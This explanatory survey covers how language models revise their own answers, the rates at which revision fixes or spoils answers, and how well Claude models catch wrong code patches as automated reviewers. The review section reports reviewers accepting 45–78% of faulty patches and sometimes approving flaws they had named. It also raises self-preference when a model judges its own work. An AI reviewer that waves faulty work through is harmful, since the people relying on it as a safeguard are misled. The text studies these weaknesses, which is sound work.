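Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, using different names for the quantities. Their "confidence level" (CL) is the chance that a right answer stays right, or 1 − γ, and their "critique score" (CS) is c. Their limit, CS / (1 − CL + CS), therefore equals c / (c + γ). Liu and Meng describe the same process as a two-state Markov model, in which each round moves an answer between correct and incorrect with fixed probabilities. Accuracy in such a model settles at the same limit.

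Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-4 Turbo, and eight datasets. They estimated c and γ from one round of revision and used them to predict the next few. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. For Llama3-8B, the two rates stayed almost constant, and the model reached about the same final accuracy when the researchers set its starting accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%.

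The experimental set-up suits the theory, however, because the model saw only its latest answer in each round and the prompt just repeated the question. An agent that remembers earlier rounds of criticism may behave differently.

### Finding errors and fixing them

If the agent revises only when the reviewer objects, c and γ are each the product of two rates. Suppose the shop's reviewer flags half of the wrong drafts, and the agent repairs 60% of those. Then c = 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. If the reviewer also flags 10% of the right drafts, and the agent spoils 40% of those, then γ = 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. With these rates, an agent that starts at 60% accuracy gains 9.6 points, and one that starts at 95% loses 2.3 points.

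The split also shows how trustworthy a flag has to be. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, derives the condition. If R is the repair rate for flagged wrong answers and D the damage rate for flagged right ones, revising pays off only when the share of flags that are justified exceeds

D / (R + D)

For the shop, this is 0.40 / (0.60 + 0.40), or 40%. With the 60% agent, the reviewer flags 20 wrong drafts and 6 right ones, so 77% of its flags are justified. With the 95% agent, it flags 2.5 wrong drafts and 9.5 right ones, so 21% are justified. The reviewer is equally good in both cases, but the better agent makes fewer errors for it to find.

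Hegde tested this on 1,319 school maths problems with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model that got 367 right at the first attempt. A separate detector flagged 473 of the 952 wrong answers and 67 of the 367 right ones, so 87.6% of its flags were justified, just above the 85.9% needed to break even. Retrying the flagged problems repaired 58 wrong answers and spoiled 50 right ones, a net gain of 8, which is well within chance. Hegde estimates that the net gain would have been 66 with a perfect detector and the same number of retries, or with the existing detector and twice the repair rate. The estimate for the perfect detector depends on the extra errors it would find being just as easy to repair.

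Other models are also bad at correcting wrong answers. On the multiple-choice questions in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, yet their accuracy hardly changed. In another test, the researchers told three models which answers were wrong. Two of them then fixed only 17% of those answers, while guessing randomly among the remaining options would have fixed a third.

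Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, found that the bottleneck was instead detecting errors. Their software checks a model's chemical claims against reference databases and gives the model the reference value when a claim fails. Because they were given the correct value, models repaired 80–97% of flagged errors, but the share of errors flagged ranged from 19% to 94% depending on the type of claim. For molecular formulas, the software flagged 82% of errors and the models repaired 97% of those, so c was about 0.80. Starting from an error rate of 22%, this gives 4.5% after revision, close to the measured 4%. The rates came from the same runs as the measured figure, so the match confirms the accounting but is little evidence of how well it would predict the results of new runs.

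Whether an agent needs a better reviewer or better repairs therefore depends partly on what the feedback contains. Polat and colleagues also added a second detector for formation energies, which measure how stable a compound is. The detector flagged a claim when repeated answers disagreed. Adding it raised the share of errors flagged from 19% to about 94% but didn't improve accuracy. The second detector supplied no reference value, so only 46% of the flagged answers were right after another attempt. For one model, it also flagged 94% of the correct answers.

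*When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) builds the break-even rule into a system that answers financial questions. The system measures beforehand how often each kind of edit fixes an answer and how often it damages one, and leaves the draft alone if no edit has a positive expected gain. It also limits what an edit can change. If it detects a possible omission, it may add text but can't rewrite what is there.

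Multiplying the detection rate by the correction rate works only if the model revises just the answers it flags. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measured the two steps separately. One model detected 10% of its errors but corrected 29%, while another detected 82% and corrected 27%. A model can fix an error it never noticed by solving the problem again.

### What external feedback changes

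Outside information can raise c by supplying a missing fact, as the chemical databases did. It can also lower γ by preventing needless revisions. Suppose checking each refund against the order database cuts the shop reviewer's false flags from 10% of right drafts to 1%. If nothing else changes, γ falls from 0.04 to 0.004. The break-even accuracy rises from 88.2% to 98.7%, and the 95% agent gains 1.1 points instead of losing 2.3.

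With a perfect check, the agent never revises a correct draft, so γ = 0 and the limit is 100%, provided the agent has some chance of fixing every error. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by stopping the revision of each answer as soon as it was correct. This required known answers, which a live shop doesn't have.

An unreliable check can lower accuracy. Polat and colleagues compared models' figures for band gaps, a property that affects how a material conducts electricity, with a database of calculated values. The check flagged 116 figures as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental measurements. They didn't match because the database's method of calculation gives systematically lower values. A model that changed its answers to match the database would have made those correct figures wrong.

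Such flags can lower accuracy most for agents that are nearly always right. In another of the team's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 initially gave all 35 physical constants correctly, but their accuracy fell to 97.1% and 94.3% after the checking loop. The software had used an outdated convention for one constant, and correcting the reference eliminated both models' drops in accuracy.

### When the rates change

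The shop's example used c = 0.40 for both agents, which may be too high for the more accurate one because its remaining errors are likely to be harder. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that the weaker models it tested corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as the strongest did. So a developer can't apply rates measured on one agent to a more accurate one.

The contents of the prompt can also affect how many correct programs a second pass breaks. Reitich had Llama 3.2 write a program for each of 960 tasks and then revise the 357 that passed their tests. Llama broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and its own program, and 100 when the prompt also included material from Mistral. The model, instruction, starting programs and tests were the same both times. The experiment didn't cover the 603 programs that had failed at first, so the extra material could still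 have raised accuracy overall, but only if it had led Llama to repair more than 72 additional programs.

Averages over a mix of tasks can hide large differences between them. Reitich sorted the arithmetic problems into five levels of complexity, estimated c and γ on two sets of problems, and used them to predict Mistral's accuracy on a third. When the third set had the same mix of levels, predictions from one pair of rates for all problems were off by 0.8 points on average, about the same as predictions from separate rates for each level. When it contained only one level, the single pair gave an error of 7.1 points and the separate rates 3.8. A shop that measures its rates on routine returns could likewise mispredict accuracy on disputed payments.

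Measured rates can still be a useful guide. When Llama used Mistral's solutions, the rates from two sets predicted a loss at every level of the third. Across the three choices of third set, using the solutions lowered average accuracy from 84.9% to 64.9%, so a developer who followed the prediction would have avoided this loss by leaving that step out.

The assumption of constant rates is weakest when an agent revises many times, because the agent fixes the easy errors first. Suppose that of the 60% agent's 40 wrong drafts, revision fixes 80% of one half and can never fix the other half. The first round still corrects 16 drafts, so c = 0.40 and accuracy reaches 73%. But the agent can never fix most of the remaining errors. If it can fix newly spoiled drafts 80% of the time, accuracy reaches only 75.0% after the second round, instead of the 80.2% expected under constant rates, and levels off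 just above 75%.

Shrinking gains alone don't show this is happening, since constant rates produce them too. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), for example, seven models gained most from their first attempt to repair a program and very little from the third and fourth. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) has more direct evidence from GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if another of the model's first attempts at the same task had passed. In about 38% to 49% of the cases that never recovered, depending on how much history the model saw, the model repeated the same wrong program for ten attempts, so c was effectively zero.

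A fallible grader can even record corrections and corruptions that never happened. Suppose the grader from the earlier calculations, which passes 90% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones, grades each draft twice with independent mistakes. If the agent is right 60% of the time and the revision changes nothing, the grades will show that the revision fixed 31% of the failures and spoiled 19% of the successes. Both rates should be zero, but the false changes cancel out on average, so the measured accuracy stays the same.

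## What happens when models revise their own answers

In March 2023, two papers reported large gains from having language models criticise their own work and try again. Later experiments often found that performance fell. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the feedback each experiment supplied and in how well the models did on the first attempt.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes an output, writes feedback on it, and rewrites the output with that feedback in the prompt, for up to four rounds. The model receives no outside information during this process. GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gained about 20 points on average across seven tasks.

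That average mixes different kinds of score. For dialogue, evaluators chose between the first reply and the revised one. They preferred GPT-4's revised reply in 74.6% of comparisons and its first reply in 25.4%, which the paper counts as a gain of 49.2 points. On school maths problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, the three models gained 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT reported that everything looked good for 94% of the maths answers, although only about 75% of its first answers were right. The gain on maths rose above 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

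Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, let an agent start a task over after a failure. An evaluator scores the attempt, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the agent keeps its last few reflections in memory for the next attempt. The feedback differed by task:

- HotPotQA has questions that take several facts from Wikipedia to answer. A program compared each answer with the reference answer, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. With a search tool, GPT-4 went from 39% to 51% on 100 questions.
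- ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores. A simple rule triggered a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts.
- For programming tasks, the model wrote up to six tests of its own and ran its program on them. GPT-4 went from 80% to 91% on a set called HumanEval, but from 80% to 77% on another called MBPP.

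The HotPotQA result depends on known answers. The programming feedback is partly external because it comes from running the program, but the model also writes the expected results and can get them wrong. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were faulty, compared with 1% on HumanEval. Of the MBPP programs that failed those tests, 59% were correct, so most of the programs sent back for revision didn't need it.

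Shinn and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, using 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% at the first attempt and 68% with both tests and reflection. With reflection but no tests it solved 52%, because it couldn't detect when a program was already correct and kept editing. With tests but no written reflection it stayed at 60%. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so the exact sizes mean little, but the pattern, like the MBPP result, suggests that the method depends on the quality of the tests.

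### Taking away the correct answers

Huang and colleagues measured how much of the reported gain remained without labels. GPT-4 first solved 191 of 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After it reviewed its answers once without outside feedback, 183 were right, and after a second review, 178 were. When the experimenters used the correct answers to decide which solutions GPT-4 should review, the total rose to 195.

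The totals don't show how many of GPT-4's nine wrong answers the first review fixed, so it may have spoiled anywhere from 8 to 17 right answers, a corruption rate of 4.2% to 8.9%. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many it fixed. By McNemar's test, the probability that chance would produce such an uneven split between fixed and spoiled answers is 0.008 if the review fixed none and 0.17 if it fixed all nine.

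Models other than GPT-4 also scored lower after reviewing their answers once. On 200 problems, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0% and Llama 2 from 62.0% to 43.5%. GPT-3.5 fell slightly, from 75.9% to 75.1%, on the full set of 1,319.

Using labels to decide when a model stops revising can be misleading, as multiple-choice questions show. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with labels and fell to 38.1% after one review without them. Each question has five options. If labels are used to stop the model from changing any right answer, blind guessing among the remaining options will fix half of its errors in two tries, raising accuracy to 88%. Most of the 14-point gain therefore requires no skill at correction.

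Huang and colleagues raised two further objections. The first is that a single round of self-review takes three model calls. They tested a related method, debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers, against a majority vote using the same number of responses. On GSM8K, debate with nine responses reached 83.0%, while a vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. They didn't run the same comparison for self-review, but a vote among three answers reached 82.5%, while a slightly different version of GPT-3.5 reached 75.1% after three calls of self-review.

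The other objection is that the first prompt may leave out part of the task. In one of the Self-Refine tasks, a model has to write a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback step looked for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues repeated this task, revision raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they changed the first prompt to tell the model to include all the concepts, coverage reached 81.8% without any revision, and revising those drafts lowered it to 75.1%.

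Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2024 survey of the wider literature. According to Stav and colleagues, Kamoi's team argued that impractical set-ups and unfair evaluations had led researchers to overstate what self-correction can do.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is more positive. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, compares revision methods on roughly 100 questions from each of seven datasets and averages the results over several models. Self-Refine gained 5.3 points on GSM8K and 22.1 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Reflexion lost 18.8 points on GSM8K without external tools but gained 3.4 with them.

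Huang and colleagues' objections partly apply to these gains. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in a single pass gave 92.0% on GSM8K, slightly more than Self-Refine's 91.7%. The starting score on GPQA was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that the first prompt lost points for reasons other than missing knowledge, such as answers in an unusable form. A second pass can fix such problems without finding any error in the reasoning. But single-pass step-by-step reasoning scored even lower on GPQA, so a poor first prompt doesn't fully explain the gains.

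### Finding an error and fixing it

Huang and colleagues concluded that models fail at self-correction because they can't judge whether their reasoning is right. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. The researchers collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by the model PaLM 2 to simple tasks such as sorting words, following swapped objects and doing arithmetic. For most tasks, at least three people marked the first wrong step, and they agreed almost perfectly. In one solution, PaLM 2 was sorting four words and omitted "hypochlorite" at the fourth step.

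Five models then had to name the first wrong step or state that there was none. GPT-4 did best, getting 52.9% right when it judged each step separately with a yes or no. Asking for written reasoning about every step greatly improved results on some tasks and greatly worsened them on others. With written reasoning, GPT-4 scored 91% on swapped objects but only 10% on logical deduction, where it had scored 68% with yes-or-no answers. Closer checking also produced more false alarms on correct solutions, probably because each extra judgement is another chance to flag a mistake that isn't there.

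When Tyen and colleagues told the model where the first mistake was, it improved on all five tasks and made few correct answers wrong. They also trained a small classifier on other tasks, and it located mistakes better than a prompted large model did.

Four of the five models were checking another model's work, so the 52.9% doesn't measure self-review. The models are also old, but a later paper, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), reports that models had trouble finding the first wrong step in a maths solution even when they could see the reference solution.

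### Answers that are easy to check

Stav and colleagues chose tasks on which self-review had a better chance of helping. In one of them, SAT, the model is given a logical formula and must find true-or-false values that satisfy it. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking a proposed set only requires going through the formula clause by clause. The other tests include BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after one intrinsic revision.

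| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

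Gemini Pro stands for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and BBEH and for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE.

On SAT, Mistral Large corrected half of its wrong answers and changed only 6% of its right answers to wrong ones. Even the strongest model improved. At its starting accuracy, changing just over 3% of its right answers to wrong ones would have cancelled out any gain, but it changed none.

The HLE gains look less like the result of models correcting their mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed 12% of its wrong ones. Its score still rose by 2.5 points because it had so few right answers to lose, though that difference may be chance. A model that sampled a new answer to most questions would produce a similar pattern.

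Claude Haiku 4.5 also did worse after revising its answers in Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. The model replaced its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. No clue is simply right or wrong, so a reviewer can find something to improve in almost any clue. The other four models scored higher after revising, although the gain was clear only for the two Gemini models.

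Within BBEH, revision helped more on subtasks that two model judges had rated as easier to verify (correlation 0.65). The gain also correlated with their ratings of how much reasoning a subtask needed (0.54). No human labels support these ratings, and Stav and colleagues treat the analysis as indicative.

They also didn't compare revision with other uses of the same computation, such as working longer on the first answer to a formula, or producing several answers and checking each one. The SAT results show that a second pass can help without outside information, but not that revising is the best use of a second pass. For formulas, a short program can check the answers without mistakes.

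### Twenty-nine open-weight models

Revision did less well in a broader test. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested intrinsic revision on three datasets, using 29 models with downloadable weights. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations.

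Twelve of the 20 losses on BoolQ were smaller than one point, so counting losses makes the result look worse than it is. At the other extreme, Devstral 2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. Random guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so much of that drop may come from answers that the software couldn't read and counted as wrong.

The largest gain on GSM8K also needs careful interpretation. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, fixing 381 answers and spoiling 44, or 19% of those it had got right. But the older Llama 2 started at 62% on a sample of the same problems in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Many of Zhang's other GSM8K starting scores are also very low. On the first attempt, these models probably had too little room to work, or had to answer in a form they handled badly, and the second pass made up for some of that.

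Zhang tested the effect of wording by giving 11 models five instructions for revising the same first answers on BoolQ. Two instructions encouraged a model to keep its answer, two encouraged it to switch, and a neutral one asked for a quick check and a change only if the passage clearly contradicted the answer. Average accuracy fell with all five. The neutral instruction lowered it least, and stronger encouragement to switch made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Huang and colleagues had seen a similar effect with Llama 2, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell 18.5 points when they asked it to report any serious problems but only 4 when they asked it to verify the answer and explain.

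A developer can also decide in advance which answers to revise. Zhang trained a *gate*, a small classifier that uses features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer has the right format, to predict whether revision will help. The results varied widely across three models.

| Model and dataset | Never revise | Always revise | Revise when the gate agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
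| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate kept many useful revisions and blocked many harmful ones. For Llama, nearly all the improvement came from revising, and for Qwen3-Coder, the gate blocked a 28-point gain. A gate therefore has to beat both simple policies to be worth using. Zhang also tried choosing the best of the three policies for each model and dataset, but the chosen policy still scored below the first answers in 10 of 82 settings.

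Zhang reports gaps in the records behind these figures. Complete paired records were available for only two models on GSM8K. One of them, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 correct ones wrong, but about half of its first attempts had hit the token limit before finishing their reasoning. Zhang couldn't confirm that every gate had been tested on cases separate from those used to build it. In three settings, the gate is recorded as allowing every revision, yet the accuracy doesn't match that of always revising. The before-and-after scores are better evidence than the gate results, which Zhang calls exploratory.

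### Revising or answering again

If a model changes an answer after reviewing it, the review may not have caused the change. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tests this by comparing two kinds of second attempt. In one, a model sees its previous answer and decides whether to keep it. In the other, it answers the question again without seeing the first answer. The researchers repeated both ten times with five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

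On 709 four-option maths questions, four models did about equally well whether they revised their answers or answered again, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 2.0 points worse when it revised. On questions about the order of events, Claude did 1.8 points better when it revised, and the other four again showed no clear difference. According to the paper's text, revision never significantly beat answering again, but its results table contains this one exception.

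In a third task, the models predicted the star rating, from 1 to 10, that accompanied a film review. Revision made all five models worse, with squared errors 8% to 29% larger than when they answered afresh. Part of the increase came from the prompt, which presented the earlier rating as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. When told to revise only after identifying a specific error, the models made far fewer changes, and revision still increased their errors, but by less.

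Paid annotators went through the same two passes. On the maths questions, their average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while the models' accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 points. People made fewer changes, and a larger share of those changes were improvements. DeepSeek-R1 started at 95%, so it had little to gain, but the other four models started at or below the human level. The human gain is harder to interpret because only the models also answered again from scratch. Some annotators may have improved because they read the question more carefully the second time.

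The researchers then told each model whether its first answer to a maths question was right or wrong, without revealing the correct option. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41% of its errors, Claude 37% and GPT-4o 33%. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 fixed only 17%, about half of what guessing would fix. They may have done worse than guessing because a model gets a question wrong when the correct option seems implausible to it, and being told about the error doesn't make that option seem more plausible.

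All five models kept at least 97% of the answers they were told were right, which accounted for much of the benefit for the weaker models. The result is also consistent with Tyen and colleagues' finding that models can correct known mistakes. Tyen and colleagues told their models where the reasoning went wrong, which is more useful than telling them only that it went wrong.

The paper concludes that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by revising without external information. The SAT results contradict this as a general rule. A formula already contains everything needed to check an answer, and a second pass can use information that was available on the first pass but not fully worked out. The conclusion fits the film ratings much better, because nothing in a review settles whether its author gave seven stars or eight. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, also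 lost 0.4 and 1.1 points on the maths questions after revising.

### Feedback from a logic solver

*LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) adds an outside check. Its models solve puzzles by writing programs in Answer Set Programming, a language for stating rules and constraints. A separate program called a solver then searches for a solution that satisfies those rules and constraints. The model receives the solver's output and either accepts the result or rewrites its program. The tests include logic grids, unusual Sudokus, planning problems and rules with exceptions.

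Averaged over five models, accuracy was 54.6% with the first program and 78.0% with revisions. OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most, going from 36.6% to 82.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 83.7% to 93.9% and needed fewer than one revision for every two problems. DeepSeek V3 averaged more than five revisions per problem but only went from 31.5% to 45.0%.

Ishay and Lee also sorted the four stronger models' failures on the grid puzzles and Sudokus by what was wrong with the final program.

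| Fault in the final program | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error, so the program doesn't run | 360 | 18 |
| Constraints that no solution can satisfy | 116 | 104 |
| A solution, but a wrong one | 117 | 127 |
| Ran out of time | 17 | 9 |

Failures fell by 352 in total, and syntax errors alone fell by 342. The solver is most useful when a program doesn't run at all, because its error message identifies a specific fault and there is no correct answer that a revision could make wrong. When a program runs but gives a wrong solution, the solver reports success, because it checks the solution against the program, not the original puzzle.

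The model still has to notice that kind of error itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong on 5% of the results it accepted, and DeepSeek V3 on 37%. On one test of rules with exceptions, revision lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 97.5% to 93.8%. The main results also don't compare revision with an equal amount of extra sampling, such as writing several programs and keeping the first that runs. Such sampling would probably remove many syntax errors too, so part of the 23-point gain may not depend on the solver's messages.

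### Why the studies disagree

How much revision helps depends a good deal on the quality of the first attempt. An incomplete prompt or too little room for reasoning leaves easy errors for a second pass to fix, as in the concept-writing task and probably in some of Zhang's maths results. A good first prompt prevents those errors, so only the harder ones remain. When starting accuracy is high, revision also has more right answers to spoil, but it can still help, as it did when Gemini improved on SAT from 97%.

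How easily a model can check an answer matters at least as much. The same kind of intrinsic review produced large gains on logical formulas and losses on film ratings. GSM8K solutions are hard to check because a wrong one can look consistent from start to finish. Checking it often means solving the problem again, with the same chance of making the same mistake.

Results with feedback aren't evidence about intrinsic review, even where the papers call the method self-correction. Correct labels keep right answers from being revised, and test results and solver messages identify particular faults. A model that only rereads its own work has none of this help. Preference scores can also mislead, because a reply can become more pleasant to read without becoming more accurate.

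It is still unclear whether intrinsic review is worth the extra computation. Few of these experiments compare it with an alternative that uses as much computation. The closest are Huang and colleagues' test of debate and the comparison of review with answering again, which mostly showed no advantage. Researchers have also trained models specifically to revise, which may change how often they fix wrong answers and spoil right ones. None of the experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, some of which may already do much of their checking before giving a first answer.

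### From single answers to agents

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with a single answer that a model can freely replace. An agent's actions, such as sending a refund, can be hard to undo. Even in the ALFWorld experiment, the agent never had to undo its actions, because the software reset the simulated household before every new attempt.

Reviewing an agent's work also involves more than reviewing an answer. The solutions in Tyen and colleagues' experiment averaged between 5 and 25 steps, depending on the task, and GPT-4 still located the first mistake only about half the time. An agent's trajectory can have hundreds of steps, and the mistake may be a failure to look something up. But an agent can use its tools again during a review, which none of the intrinsic experiments allowed. Those experiments may therefore overstate the losses for an agent that checks the order database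 before changing a refund.

Shinn and colleagues did try one task close to the refund agent's work. In WebShop, an agent searches a simulated online shop for a product that matches a customer's request. They tested the agent on 100 requests and stopped after four attempts because it showed no sign of improving. Its reflections after failed attempts weren't useful, and it kept failing to come up with sufficiently different searches.

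## How well AI reviewers judge finished work, including their own

A reviewer that only gives a verdict or lists faults can wrongly pass or fail a draft, but it can't spoil a correct one by rewriting it. Coding agents write patches faster than people can read them, so software teams increasingly depend on such verdicts, commonly by having a second model approve or reject each patch.

### Claude models as code reviewers

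*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a November 2026 test in which three Claude 5.5 models reviewed the same 90 patches. Coding agents had written the patches for Django, a Python web framework, and all 90 had passed the ordinary tests of SWE-bench Verified. The patches were labelled mainly using the stronger SWE-ABS tests, with 55 labelled wrong and 35 correct.

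Each model reviewed every patch once each at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers, for a total of 810 reviews. The reviewer received the task description and the program with the patch applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix or the tests used to label the patches. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a fault in how the program works, not for style.

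| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
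| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

All three models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low, but even the best setting accepted 45% of them. Opus improved almost entirely between low and medium effort, Sonnet improved mostly between medium and high, and Haiku improved at both steps. Haiku at high effort caught 27 wrong patches, almost as many as the 29 that Opus caught at medium, for about 8% of the cost. The sample is too small to establish whether the two are equally accurate.

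The researchers preregistered only the Opus part, publicly filing their predictions and planned analysis before the first review. They correctly predicted that high effort would accept fewer wrong patches than low effort. High effort caught 13 that low effort had accepted, while low effort caught one that high effort had accepted. They also correctly predicted that medium effort would be at most 15 points worse than high. The difference was 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from −6.5 to 10.8. Their third prediction, that medium effort would cost at least 30% less than high, was wrong because the typical saving was 20%.

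The Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory because the team never filed the plan for those models and replaced its hypotheses after collecting the data. Haiku's improvement from low to high effort was statistically clear, but Sonnet's narrowly missed the significance threshold after correction for multiple tests.

The low rate of false fails probably makes the models' checking look more careful than it was, because a reviewer that approves work by default will also rarely reject a correct patch. At low effort, Opus accepted 33 correct patches, 12 of them without using any reasoning tokens.

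### What the review adds

SWE-ABS rejects about one in six of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests. Suppose a team receives 600 such patches, of which 500 are correct and 100 wrong. Without a reviewer, 83.3% of the patches it merges would be correct. At the rates in the experiment, Opus at high effort would accept about 471 of the correct patches and 45 of the wrong ones, so the share of correct patches among those accepted would be:

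471 / (471 + 45) ≈ 91.2%

At low effort, Opus would accept the same 471 correct patches and about 67 wrong ones, so 87.5% of the patches it accepted would be correct. Moving from low to high effort would raise that share from 87.8% to 90.3% for Sonnet and from about 86% to 89.7% for Haiku.

Opus at high effort would reject about 55 wrong patches and 29 correct ones, so about a third of its rejections would be mistakes, compared with almost half at low effort. These figures depend on only two false fails among 35 correct patches, and the 95% interval for the false-fail rate runs from about 2% to 19%. If the true rate were near the upper end, the reviewer would reject more correct patches than wrong ones.

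### How far to trust the labels

After collecting the data, the team rechecked all 90 labels against written rules and changed 11. Eight patches went from wrong to correct. In seven of those cases, the failing test had checked a detail of the official fix that the task description didn't specify, and in the eighth, the test was broken. Three patches went from correct to wrong because they didn't handle an input that the official fix did.

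Changing labels after seeing the reviewers' verdicts could bias the labels toward those verdicts. The team reduced this risk by checking every label, not only the ones a reviewer disagreed with, and by also publishing the results under the original labels. Opus's false-pass rate under the original labels was 72% at low effort and 55% at high effort, and the same two predictions held.

A larger doubt is whether the patches still labelled wrong really are wrong. The team had Opus 5.5 judge whether each task description required the behaviour that the failing test checked. Its answer was yes for only 6 of the 55 patches, no for 32 and unclear for 14. The other three had no failing test. Among the 23 patches left after excluding the 32, Opus's false-pass rate falls from 57% at low effort to 35% at high effort, but with so few patches the difference could be chance (p = 0.06).

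Many of the apparent false passes may therefore be reasonable verdicts. But the study used Opus both to review the patches and to decide whether the tests were fair, and no person checked its decisions. If Opus overlooks a requirement when it reviews a patch, it may overlook it again when it judges the test.

The written reviews point to the same problem. In 111 of the 290 false passes, the reviewer described the fault that the failing test checks and accepted the patch anyway. It may have underestimated the fault, or correctly judged that the task didn't require fixing it. In 18 of the 27 false fails, the reviewer identified a real defect that the official fix also has. These counts also come from AI models, and no human checked them.

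Opus had also memorized many of the official fixes in training. In a separate test, given only the task descriptions, it reproduced 67% of the fixes' changed lines that didn't appear in those descriptions. This didn't seem to help it review. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches on tasks whose fix it had fully reproduced and 31% on the others. Perhaps it accepted patches that resembled the memorized fix, or perhaps those tasks were harder to review. Its error rates on private code could differ.

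Shen develops Trust My Bot, a system for running agents that includes this kind of review step, and Zhang is a member of the project. Their conclusion that no setting is a strong safeguard doesn't obviously promote the product, and they have published most of the data.

### Why a model might judge its own work badly

Shen and colleagues didn't vary who had written the patches. When a model reviews its own work, three different problems could make it too lenient:

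- *Self-preference*: the model rates its own output above equally good output from another source.
- *Shared blind spots*: the reviewer has the same gaps in knowledge as the author, so it misses the fault even if it has no preference for the work.
- *Anchoring*: the conversation that produced the work, with its instructions and reasoning, makes the result look right.

Anchoring and gaps in the model's knowledge call for different remedies. Reviewing in a new conversation removes the anchor but doesn't change what the model knows. A different model may miss different errors, although it can also be a worse reviewer.

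### Reviewing in a fresh session

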